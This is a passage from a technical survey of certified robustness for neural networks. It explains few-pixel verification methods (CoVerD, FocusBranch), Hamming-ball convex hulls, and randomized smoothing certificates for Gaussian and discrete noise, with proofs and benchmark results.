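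The largest blocks are also the most likely to fail, so a covering's speed depends on how much its block sizes vary as well as on their average. CoVerD uses formulas for the mean and variance of the block sizes to predict which candidate covering will be fastest, because building every candidate would take too much time and memory. It then constructs only that one, generating the blocks as it needs them.

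CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four changed pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five. It completed some proofs for six pixels within 42 minutes. It finished 73% of the hardest problems within a five-hour limit.

### The convex hull of a Hamming ball

Both verifiers prove more than they need to within each block, because they let all 34 pixels of a typical block change at once, although the attacker can change only four. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) uses the actual limit. It first derives the convex hull of the Hamming ball, which is the smallest convex set that contains the ball.

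For an image y, let δᵢ(y) be how far pixel i has moved from its original value, as a fraction of the distance available in that direction. If a grey pixel starts at 0.6, moving it to 0.3 gives a fraction of 0.5, since that is halfway to black. Moving it to 0.8, halfway to white, also gives 0.5. The convex hull consists of all images y that stay within the allowed range of values and satisfy

δ₁(y) + δ₂(y) + … + δ_d(y) ≤ t,

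where d is the number of pixels. The inequality on its own describes a stretched L1 ball, so the hull is the part of this L1-like set that lies inside the box of allowed images. For colour images, δᵢ is the largest of the pixel's three fractions.

One half of the proof shows that the intersection of the box and the L1-like set contains the convex hull of the Hamming ball. An image in the ball has at most t non-zero fractions, and none exceeds 1, so their sum is at most t and the image lies in both sets. Both sets are convex, so their intersection also contains the hull.

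The other half of the proof shows that every corner of the intersection belongs to the Hamming ball. This is enough because a closed and bounded convex set is the convex hull of its corners. Suppose some fraction at a point is strictly between 0 and 1.

- If the sum is less than t, that pixel can move slightly in either direction without leaving the set. The point is then halfway between two others in the set, so it isn't a corner.
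- If the sum is exactly t, which is a whole number, at least one other fraction must also be strictly between 0 and 1. One of these fractions can rise slightly while the other falls by the same amount, or the reverse, so again the point isn't a corner.

At a corner, every fraction is therefore 0 or 1. Since they add up to at most t, no more than t pixels have changed.

A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. Hamming balls aren't convex, but this therefore doesn't make it harder to minimize a linear function over them exactly.

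### The t largest effects

The minimum is also easy to compute. A pixel's effect is the most that changing it can lower the function. In a linear function these effects add up, so the attacker does best by changing the t pixels with the largest effects. A colour pixel's effect is the sum of the largest reductions from its three values.

In the seven-pixel example, the two largest effects are 6 and 3, so the lowest margin after two changes is 10 − 9 = 1. This single calculation replaces all ten checks. The enclosing sets give looser bounds:

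| Set | Largest reduction in the margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Box of all images | all seven effects: 16 | −6 |
| L1-like set | twice the largest effect: 12 | −2 |
| Hamming ball or its convex hull | the two largest effects: 9 | 1 |

The L1-like set gives a poor bound because it allows both changes to be applied to pixel 1, making it twice as bright as white. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen proved that the share of this set's volume outside the hull shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows. The bound is still loose because a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner of the set, and the corners lie outside the box. In their tests on blocks of pixels, even the box produced more proofs than the L1-like set when more than four pixels could change.

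In a deep network, the verifier uses the t largest effects to bound each neuron's input, and then again to bound the final margin. The lines that enclose each ReLU are approximations, and the errors are large when any pixel can change. When only one pixel could change, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen certified 94 of 97 robust images for a fully connected MNIST network, in which every neuron is connected to all those in the previous layer. Four convolutional MNIST networks each had 93 to 95 robust images, and the method certified between 0 and 57 per network. It certified none for two networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, or for one trained on CIFAR-10.

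The bound is more useful inside CoVerD's blocks, where far fewer pixels can change. It lets CoVerD verify larger blocks, so fewer are needed. The new bound made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on CoVerD's hardest problems, with a geometric mean of 3.16. Some proofs took longer, but both versions finished those within minutes. The comparison excludes problems on which the original CoVerD ran out of time in all three runs.

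The same calculation works for text classifiers if an attacker can replace up to t words. It treats each word as a pixel whose values are the numbers that represent the word in the network. These values can vary within a box that contains the numbers for the original word and its possible replacements.

The auto_LiRPA library offers a version of this bound that assumes every input value is between 0 and 1, but many networks take rescaled inputs that can fall outside this range. Deng, He and colleagues (2026) report in *FOCUSBRANCH* that the library certified some images as robust even though they had known adversarial examples. These false certificates came from the implementation, since the method is sound.

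### Branching over pixels

CoVerD's subproblems require all the changed pixels to lie inside one block. FocusBranch, Deng and colleagues' verifier, can instead specify some of the changed pixels and leave the rest free. Each of its subproblems has a set S of focus pixels and a level l, and covers every attack that changes at most t − l pixels outside S. At level 0, with S empty, the subproblem covers the whole Hamming ball. At level 1, with S = {7}, it includes every attack that changes pixel 7 and up to t − 1 others.

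If the bound for the whole ball isn't positive, FocusBranch creates one subproblem for each pixel. Whenever a subproblem with pixel set S fails, FocusBranch splits it into new subproblems that each add one pixel to S. Together, these cover every attack that the failed subproblem covered. If an attack changes a pixel outside S, the subproblem that adds this pixel covers it. If all its changes are inside S, every new subproblem covers it.

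When five pixels can change, each pixel belongs to 15.5 billion sets of five, and a single successful level-1 proof rules out attacks on all of them. If these proofs succeed for all but 50 pixels, any remaining attack must change only pixels among those 50, so the next round has 1,225 pairs to check.

The bound at each step adds the l largest effects inside S to the t − l largest effects among all the remaining pixels, whether or not they are in S. In the seven-pixel example, if pixel 7 must be one of the two changed pixels, the margin can fall by at most 1 + 6 = 7, compared with 9 for the whole ball. In a deep network, the same requirement narrows the ranges of the neurons, so the lines fit each ReLU more closely.

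FocusBranch can also start at a higher level and use coverings to split S into smaller sets. Starting at level t is equivalent to CoVerD with the improved bound. To choose a starting level, FocusBranch samples subproblems at every level and predicts which plan will be fastest. If it has fixed t pixels and can't find a proof, it calls an integer programming solver. It used the solver for only 7.4% of the images it verified.

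Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They first removed images with known adversarial examples, then gave the verifiers 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network. The table counts each combination of a network and an image as one problem:

| Pixels changed | Problems | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by CoVerD with the improved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
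| 3 | 954 | 952 | 950 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

The original CoVerD proved only 100 of the 740 problems with five changed pixels. Its developers allowed five hours per problem, so the shorter time limit probably explains some of the difference.

FocusBranch also benefits from processing many subproblems at once on a graphics processor, which CoVerD doesn't do. To measure this benefit, Deng and colleagues reran both programs on one processor without parallel work, mostly with five or six changed pixels. FocusBranch proved 292 problems for fully connected networks, compared with 197 for CoVerD with the improved bound. For convolutional networks, FocusBranch proved 140 and CoVerD 155. The new way of branching therefore helps with fully connected networks, but the advantage on convolutional ones comes mainly from parallel processing.

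FocusBranch nearly always starts at level t for convolutional networks because each neuron in an early convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the image. If even one changed pixel can be anywhere, it can be the most influential pixel in that patch, so fixing the positions of the others does little to narrow the neuron's range.

An integer programming solver alone, given the whole problem with a limit on the number of changed pixels, proved robustness in 1,245 problems for the fully connected networks. FocusBranch proved 1,599, but CoVerD with the improved bound proved only 1,235, so the earlier work on coverings had brought no advantage over the solver alone on these networks. For convolutional networks, the solver alone proved none, while CoVerD with the improved bound proved about 1,000.

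### What remains out of reach

Proving robustness to three changed pixels is now routine for networks with a few thousand neurons that classify small grey images, and proving it for four is nearly routine. With six changed pixels, FocusBranch proved robustness in 57% of the problems, but the results varied widely between networks. It proved 55 of 62 problems for one MNIST network and only 4 of 47 for one Fashion-MNIST network. Five of the six fully connected networks were trained against few-pixel attacks, which generally makes robustness easier to prove. On the sixth, FocusBranch proved 13 of 59 problems.

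Larger networks are much harder to verify. The largest in these tests had 34,688 neurons, and Deng and colleagues tested it only on ten images with three changed pixels. FocusBranch proved eight of the nine problems, taking 13 minutes on average. On a CIFAR-10 network with 4,852 neurons, again with three changed pixels, it proved four of five problems. Three colour pixels contain nine values, which makes the bounds looser. None of these verifiers has results for ImageNet networks or for seven or more changed pixels.

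Faster verifiers can't raise these limits indefinitely, because the networks are often fragile. One Fashion-MNIST network classified 83 of 100 images correctly, but attacks found adversarial examples for 38 of them by changing at most six pixels.

There are so many combinations because the attacker can scatter the changes anywhere in the image. If all the changes must fit inside a 5 × 5 square, the square has only 576 possible positions in a 28 × 28 image, and a verifier can check each one as a separate box. Many of these boxes may still contain adversarial examples, since the attacker can change up to 25 pixels, but there are no longer too many boxes to check. Certificates based on voting also avoid the enumeration for scattered changes, but they certify the result of the vote rather than the network itself.

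## Certificates from voting under Gaussian noise

The verifiers described so far analyze a network's weights, which becomes harder as the network grows. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box and certifies a vote over its predictions on many noisy copies of the input. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can barely change the vote shares, regardless of the network.

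The network is called the base classifier, f, and the vote defines the smoothed classifier, g. The vote share of class c at x is

p_c(x) = the probability that f(x + η) = c,

where η is Gaussian noise. Each entry of η is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns the class with the largest vote share.

Lécuyer and colleagues proved the first robustness guarantee for such a classifier, but their radius was smaller than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the largest radius that the vote shares can justify. If the winning class A has share pA and the runner-up B has share pB, then g still returns A after any change with an L2 length below

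R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a normal draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most z. Its inverse Φ⁻¹, the probit function, gives the z for a given probability. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. If pB = 1 − pA, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 60% gives a radius of 0.13, 99% gives 1.16 and 99.9% gives 1.55.

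### The worst base classifier is a half-space

Let δ be a change with L2 length s, X a random noisy copy of x, and Y a random noisy copy of x + δ. The base classifier answers A on some region that X lands in with probability pA. To prove robustness, we need the smallest probability with which Y could land in that region.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, gives the answer. Suppose we build a region by adding points in order of the ratio of Y's density to X's density, lowest first, until the region contains X with probability pA. Among all regions that contain X with at least that probability, this one has the lowest probability of containing Y. Similarly, the cheapest way to fill a bag to a required weight is to start with the items that cost least per kilogram.

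The proof of the lemma compares this region, S, with any other region T that has at least as much X-probability. The part of T outside S must then have at least as much X-probability as the part of S outside T. For some number t, the ratio is at most t inside S and above t outside it. The part that T adds therefore has more than t units of Y-probability per unit of X-probability, while the part it leaves out has at most t, so T has at least as much Y-probability as S.

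For Gaussian noise, the ratio at a point z is

exp((2δ · (z − x) − s²) / (2σ²)),

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The region S is therefore a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The rest of the proof takes place along that one direction, where the noise is normal with standard deviation σ.

1. The half-space that X hits with probability pA ends at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x in the direction of δ.
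2. Moving the centre of the noise by s in that direction reduces the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − s/σ). The share of A at x + δ is at least this large.
3. Starting from the highest ratios instead of the lowest shows that the share of B at x + δ is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + s/σ). The same limit holds for every other class, because none has a larger share than B at x.
4. A therefore stays ahead if Φ⁻¹(pA) − s/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + s/σ, which is the same as s < R.

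For example, if σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, a change of length 1 leaves A with a share of at least Φ(2.33 − 2), or about 63%.

### Why the radius is tight, and for whom

The half-spaces in steps 1 and 3 don't overlap, so a base classifier could return A on one and B on the other. Its vote shares at x would be exactly pA and pB, and B would win once x moved more than R in direction δ. σ, pA and pB alone can't rule out this classifier, so no valid formula based only on them can give a larger radius.

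If the base classifier is linear with two classes, smoothing doesn't change its outputs, and R is the exact distance to the decision boundary. For other classifiers, R can be far smaller than the true radius. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the input is one-dimensional, σ = 1, and f returns "no" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "yes" everywhere else. At 0, "yes" gets 54% of the vote, so the certified radius is 0.1. But "yes" gets its smallest share of the vote at 0, so the smoothed classifier returns "yes" for every input and its true radius is infinite.

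The gap seems smaller on photographs. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier on images it had classified correctly and certified. The attack found an adversarial example within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the images, and within twice the radius for 53%.

### Smoothing as a Lipschitz certificate

Step 2 shows that a change of length s lowers the probit of a class's vote share by at most s/σ. Swapping x and x + δ shows that it also raises the probit by at most s/σ. The function Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ in L2 distance.

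Smoothing is thus another way to build a network with a known Lipschitz constant. If we use the probits as scores, moving the input a distance s can lower the winner's score by at most s/σ and raise a competitor's by at most s/σ, so the margin shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit of distance. Dividing the margin by 2/σ gives R. The constant depends only on σ, not on the weights, so the base classifier can be a transformer, even though standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

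Smoothing shifts the difficulty to classifying noisy images. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 length of about 0.5 × √150,528 = 194, more than a hundred times the radii that smoothing certifies. Training only on clean photographs doesn't prepare a network for this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy ones. Carlini and colleagues later used a diffusion model to remove most of the noise before running an ordinary classifier.

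### Sampling, certifying and abstaining

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly, so the certifier estimates them from samples. Cohen and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and choose the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on the class's true vote share, at an error rate of α = 0.001. They use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is based on the exact binomial distribution.
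4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second batch has to be new because the class with the most votes in the first may have been lucky, and reusing those votes would inflate its share. Step 4 assumes the worst case, that all the remaining votes go to one competitor. This reduces the certified radius only a little when one runner-up gets most of them, as Cohen and colleagues usually observed, but can reduce it substantially when the votes are scattered. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.7 and pB = 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.45 and the simplified one gives 0.26.

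Suppose σ = 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 votes agree. The lower bound on the true share is about 0.989, which gives a radius of 1.145. If the true share were known to be 0.99, the radius would be 1.163. With 990 of 1,000 votes agreeing, the radius would fall to about 0.99.

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. If all n votes agree, the lower bound on the winning class's true share is α^(1/n), since a class with that share would win every vote with probability α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. The radius grows very slowly with n, so reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes and reaching 5σ takes about 24 million.

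### What the error rate covers

Each run of the procedure has probability at most α, over its random draws, of issuing a false certificate, meaning a class and a radius within which g does not always return that class. The share of false certificates among those issued can exceed α. If none of the inputs in a test set were robust, for example, every certificate issued would be false.

Cohen and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet images with σ = 0.25 and certified 49% of them at radius 0.5 with the correct class. Some of these certificates could be false. Their correction for this puts the true figure for these images at 48.0% or higher, with 99.9% confidence. The choice of images adds more uncertainty, since a random sample of 500 has a standard error of about two percentage points.

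The guarantee also applies to g, which is defined by exact probabilities, but a program has to estimate these by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure classifies noisy copies of the input and returns the most common class if its lead over the second is statistically significant. Otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than g's answer is at most α. With α = 0.001, an attacker can therefore cause a wrong answer in at most 0.1% of runs within a correctly certified ball. The certificate doesn't protect against abstention, however, and an attacker may be able to make the vote so close that the program usually abstains.

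With σ = 0.25, the program abstained on 12% of unattacked ImageNet images when it used 100 noisy copies per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. With 100 copies, most abstentions were on images that g misclassified.

Hu and colleagues, who developed LipNeXt, argue that any chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing the chance requires many more samples. The second point is overstated. In the example with 99,000 votes, lowering the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius only from 1.145 to about 1.135. After a unanimous vote, doubling the number of samples keeps the radius the same. However, the error rate never reaches zero, and the proof assumes exact arithmetic, which computers don't provide.

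### Votes that the program discards

Some systems discard noisy copies that the network classifies with low confidence and count only the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that the formula must then be applied with care. The Neyman–Pearson argument applies to a class's share of all the copies, which is only 9% if the system discards nine out of ten copies and the class wins 90% of those that remain.

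Their counterexample has one input value and σ = 1. The system discards noisy copies between −1 and 1, assigns class 0 to those below −1, and assigns class 1 to those above 1. At the input −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the answer changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. Counting the discarded copies in the total gives shares of 18.4% for class 0 and 13.6% for class 1, and a radius of exactly 0.1.

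The correction requires no extra runs of the network. Khilji and colleagues tested a published confidence filter and found that the answer sometimes changed inside radii computed without the correction. They also proved that the usual formula remains valid if the noisy copies the system keeps form a convex set.

### Results on ImageNet

As of 2019, only smoothing had produced certificates on full-resolution ImageNet. The table compares Cohen and colleagues' results with newer ones from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025). It gives certified accuracy in percent at several L2 radii, where radius 0 means clean accuracy.

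| Method | σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise (2019) | 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training on noise (2019) | 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 |
| Training on noise (2019) | 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 |
| Diffusion denoising | 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Diffusion denoising | 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 0.5 or 1.0 | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
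| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The zeros occur because even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited radius. With σ = 0.5, the limit is 1.91 for 100,000 samples and 1.60 for the 10,000 that Sun and colleagues used. A larger σ raises the limit but hides more of the image, so no single σ is best at every radius.

Dual Randomized Smoothing chooses σ separately for each input. The original proof doesn't allow this, because it compares votes at x and x + δ under the same noise. Sun and colleagues prove that σ only has to stay constant near the input. If σ is constant within distance R_σ of x, and the usual formula gives radius R, then the smaller of R and R_σ is a valid radius. To obtain R_σ, they treat the choice of σ as a classification problem and smooth that classifier too, with a fixed amount of noise. Each of the two certificates gets half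 of the allowed error rate. On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.6 seconds per image, about 60% longer than the 14.1 seconds for standard smoothing.

Sun and colleagues report that Dual Randomized Smoothing improves on Multiscale, an earlier method that also varies σ, by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These are relative improvements, equal to between 2.8 and 7.0 percentage points. Multiscale does better at radius 2.0. Diffusion denoising with a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than Dual Randomized Smoothing at the three smaller radii, but certifies nothing at 2.0. Dual Randomized Smoothing is therefore useful mainly to someone who needs a single classifier for both small and large radii.

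Denoising is far ahead of Lipschitz networks on ImageNet, with 52.4% certified accuracy at radius 1 compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. But LipNeXt needs only one run per image, while Sun and colleagues ran a 552-million-parameter denoiser and a 305-million-parameter classifier 10,000 times on each image. The two approaches are closer on CIFAR-10, where denoising with σ = 0.25 reached 57.0% at radius 0.5 and the largest LipNeXt reached 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42.

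*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) combines less conservative confidence intervals with bounds on the base classifier's Lipschitz constant, and reports larger certified radii. When all n votes go to one class, no valid lower bound on that class's probability based only on the vote count can exceed α^(1/n). Better intervals should help most when votes are spread over several classes or there are few samples.

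*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the input, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any base classifier, but only if the bound on pA is valid, so a certificate from the linear approximation is only as reliable as the bound on the approximation's error.

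### The dimension barrier

Cohen and colleagues expected other kinds of noise to give similar guarantees for other distances, and this turned out to be true for L1. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, used uniform noise to certify 42% of ImageNet images at an L1 radius of 2, compared with 26% for earlier work with Laplace noise. Discrete noise gives similar guarantees for Hamming distance. For Lp distances with p above 2, including L-infinity, three teams found in 2020 that no choice of noise helps much.

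A Gaussian certificate with L2 radius R converts to an Lp radius of only R · d^(1/p − 1/2) for p above 2, where d is the input dimension. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 1.75 is just enough to cover an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Dual Randomized Smoothing certified 8.8% of images at that L2 radius, while the best methods designed for L-infinity certify about 42% at 8/255.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues showed in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) that this loss is mostly unavoidable when the noise is independent for each input value. For example, a base classifier might add up all d values and compare the total with a threshold. Positive and negative noise largely cancel, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by a moves the total by a · d, with no cancellation. A change of a few times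 σ/√d per value is therefore enough to change the outcome of the vote.

For symmetric, continuous noise with standard deviation σ, they proved that the certified Lp radius is at most

(σ / (2√2)) · d^(1/p − 1/2) · (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB).

For ImageNet images with σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Gaussian noise gives an L-infinity radius of 0.76/255, and no noise of this kind can give more than 2.3/255. Kumar and colleagues also found that Gaussian noise is the best, up to a constant factor, in a family that includes Laplace noise. Uniform noise between −b and b does much worse, with an L-infinity radius below 2b/d.

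Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption of independence and asked how much noise a guarantee requires. If the guarantee has to hold for every base classifier, shifting the noise by any allowed change must be hard to detect, because a classifier that could detect the shift could change its votes. The noise must therefore be widely spread in the direction of every allowed change. The corners of an L-infinity ball of radius ε are ε√d from its centre in L2 distance, and the ball contains at least d/2 mutually perpendicular changes of about this length. The noise has to be spread out in all of their directions at once.

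To certify an Lp radius of ε on inputs with d values, the variance of the noise must grow at least in proportion to ε² · d^(1 − 2/p) for 99% of those values. For L-infinity, this is ε² · d. On ImageNet inputs where the winning class leads by more than 50 percentage points, the theorem implies that certifying an L-infinity radius of 8/255 requires a typical standard deviation of at least 0.6 per value, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The constants in the proof are loose, and Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of 18. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing an L2 radius by √d gives close to the best L-infinity radius that smoothing can certify.

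Yang, Duan and colleagues show that, for p above 2, a certifier that uses only the vote shares can't achieve useful certified accuracy at Lp radii much larger than d^(1/p − 1/2). This holds for any noise distribution, even one that varies arbitrarily from input to input. The result limits accuracy directly, whereas a need for large noise doesn't by itself prove that accuracy must be low.

Higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise, so raising the resolution doesn't necessarily make the barrier worse. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise. Cohen and colleagues used this to show that doubling an image's width and height allows twice the σ and twice the L2 radius. Since √d also doubles, the L-infinity radius stays the same. The barrier is therefore most serious when extra input values don't make the image easier to recognise through noise.

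### Using more than the vote shares

All three results concern guarantees that must hold either for every base classifier with the same vote shares or for every base classifier. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) reply in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* that a certifier can gather more information about the particular classifier it is given.

They illustrate the problem with noise drawn uniformly from an L2 ball. Suppose that the base classifier gives the same answer on every noisy copy of x. When x moves, the ball moves with it, and the certifier has to assume that the answer is different everywhere in the part of the new ball that lies outside the original. In high dimensions, that part is nearly the whole ball. With 3,072 input values, moving the ball by a tenth of its radius leaves only about 0.6% of its volume overlapping the original, so the certificate fails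 even if the classifier gives the same answer everywhere.

Ettedgui and colleagues propose using one kind of noise for the vote and several others only to study the base classifier. The smoothed classifier stays the same, so its accuracy does too. They prove that enough kinds of noise can bring the certificate as close as desired to the best possible one. The number of kinds their proof uses grows exponentially with the dimension, although prior knowledge about the decision boundary can reduce it greatly. For nearly half of the CIFAR-10 images that their networks classified correctly, the winner's share rose when they slightly enlarged the ball of noise, which means that the standard certificate for those images is smaller than it could be.

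Earlier teams obtained larger radii by also using the slope or curvature of the vote shares. Ettedgui and colleagues say that estimating even the slopes takes an extreme amount of computation.

A certificate that uses extra information can only prove robustness that the smoothed classifier already has. Kumar and colleagues' summing classifier really is fragile, so no certificate could give it a larger radius. For L2 distance, the attacks on ImageNet found adversarial examples within twice the certified distance for 53% of images, so even a perfect certificate couldn't double the radius for those images. There may be more to gain for L-infinity, because a real network's weakest direction may be quite different from the uniform change for which dividing by √d is exact.

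## Voting certificates for Hamming and edit distance

Gaussian noise suits values that an attacker can change by small amounts. A word in a sentence or a bit in a file either stays the same or becomes something else, so certificates for such data use other kinds of random change. A certifier can replace values at random, hide most of them, or base each vote on a different part of the input. In each case, changing a few positions can affect only a limited share of the votes, however the network processes its input.

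### Random replacement

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, keep each value with a fixed probability and otherwise replace it with one of the other possible values, chosen at random. For binary data, this means flipping each bit with a fixed probability. Suppose class A wins with vote share pA at x, and x′ differs from x in r positions. The smallest share that A could have at x′ comes from three steps:

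1. Group the possible noisy copies by how many times likelier each one is to come from x than from x′.
2. Assume that A's votes come from the groups with the highest ratios. Fill these groups in order until their total probability at x reaches pA, using only part of the last group if necessary.
3. Add up the probability of the filled groups at x′.

If the result is above 1/2, A still wins at x′. This is the Neyman–Pearson argument from the Gaussian proof, with groups of copies instead of a half-space.

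For example, let each bit flip with probability 0.2, and let x and x′ differ in one bit, which is 0 in x and 1 in x′. The other bits are the same in both inputs and get the same noise, so only this bit affects the ratio. Noisy copies with a 0 there have a total probability of 0.8 at x and 0.2 at x′. If pA = 0.9, then in the worst case the classifier labels all of these copies A, which accounts for 0.8 of the 0.9. The remaining 0.1 comes from copies with a 1, which are four times as likely at x′ as at x. A's share at x′ is therefore at least 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.6, so A still wins.

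Rounding Gaussian noise produces the same flips. If σ = 0.594, adding noise to a bit and rounding to 0 or 1 flips it with probability 0.2. The L2 formula then also gives a certificate, since r flips have an L2 length of √r, but it requires more votes:

| Flipped bits | Share needed with random replacement | Share needed with the Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 99.1% |
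| 3 | 99.22% | 99.82% |
| 4 | 99.28% | 99.96% |

The Gaussian formula has to allow for classifiers that exploit the unrounded values, which this classifier never sees.

Lee and colleagues compared the two formulas on MNIST digits with every pixel set to black or white. For the same smoothed network, the average certified radius was 3.46 pixels with their method and 1.80 with the Gaussian formula. They also checked every possible change of one or two pixels. The network was correct and robust to one changed pixel on 95.4% of images, and the certificates covered 92.1%. For two pixels, the figures were 92.6% and 77.4%, so the certificates missed many robust images.

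On ImageNet, where each colour value counted as a position, their certified accuracy was 53.8% for one changed value and 17.6% for seven. Gaussian noise gave 37.2% and 13.8%.

A certificate can be tighter if it uses more information about the base classifier than its votes. Lee and colleagues showed this with decision trees that predict a property of a molecule from 1,024 bits, each indicating a chemical substructure. Their trees use each bit at most once, so a change that matters in the left branch of a node cannot matter in the right one. Dynamic programming can then find the exact worst case by trying every way to divide the r changes between the branches. The exact bound on the predicted probability was tighter than the bound from votes alone by 0.36 on average for one changed bit, and by 0.40 for two. Without smoothing, changing one bit could always move the predicted probability to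 the wrong extreme, 0 or 1.

Lee and colleagues needed about four days to compute the thresholds for each radius and noise level on ImageNet, because they grouped noisy copies by their changes across all 150,528 values. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) used only the positions where x and x′ differ, as in the example above. This method gave the same certified accuracies, and the calculation took 2.5 milliseconds.

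### Sparse data needs two budgets

A single flip probability works badly for graphs because most pairs of nodes have no link. One version of Cora-ML, a network of citations between papers, has 2,810 nodes, so its table of possible links has about 7.9 million entries. Flipping each entry with 1% probability would add about 79,000 random links, or 28 per node, while the average node has only six real links. That much noise destroys the graph's structure, but with a much smaller flip probability the method would certify almost nothing.

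Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use a much smaller probability for adding an entry than for deleting one. The attacker also has separate budgets for deletions and additions. The proof still fills groups in order of likelihood ratio, and the number of groups is only one more than the total number of changes.

If both flip probabilities are 10%, certifying one changed entry requires 94.4% of the vote. If the noise deletes entries with probability 60% and adds them with probability 1%, certifying one deletion requires only 69.7%, and certifying one addition requires 82.5%. Deletions are easier to certify because the noise already deletes most of the entries from the base classifier's inputs.

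The gain was large when Bojchevski and colleagues certified a graph neural network on Cora-ML against changes to the nodes' attributes, which record the words in each paper. The table shows the average certified radius against attacks that only delete or only add words:

| Chance of deleting an entry | Chance of adding an entry | Certified deletions | Certified additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
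| 60% | 1% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 80% | 1% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 80% | 0% | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Robustness to changed links was harder to certify, especially to added links. Most nodes have few links, so an attacker can change a node's predicted class by linking it to a few nodes of another class. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the three kinds of graph network they tested was really robust to changed links.

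Certified deletions can still help if an attacker has already added links to the graph. The clean graph is then a few deletions away from the observed one, so a deletion certificate shows that the network would make the same prediction on the clean graph.

### Random ablation

In 2019, Levine and Feizi proposed hiding most of the input instead of replacing values. Their method, random ablation, keeps k randomly chosen positions out of d and sets the rest to a value that means "hidden". The base classifier votes on many such copies.

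Suppose an attacker changes ρ positions. Compare a copy of x with the copy of x′ that keeps the same k positions. If none of the changed positions is among them, the two copies are identical and get the same vote. The probability that at least one changed position is visible is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Each class's vote share can therefore change by at most Δ. The winner A stays ahead of the runner-up B if pA − pB > 2Δ. If nothing is known about pB, pA > 1/2 + Δ is enough.

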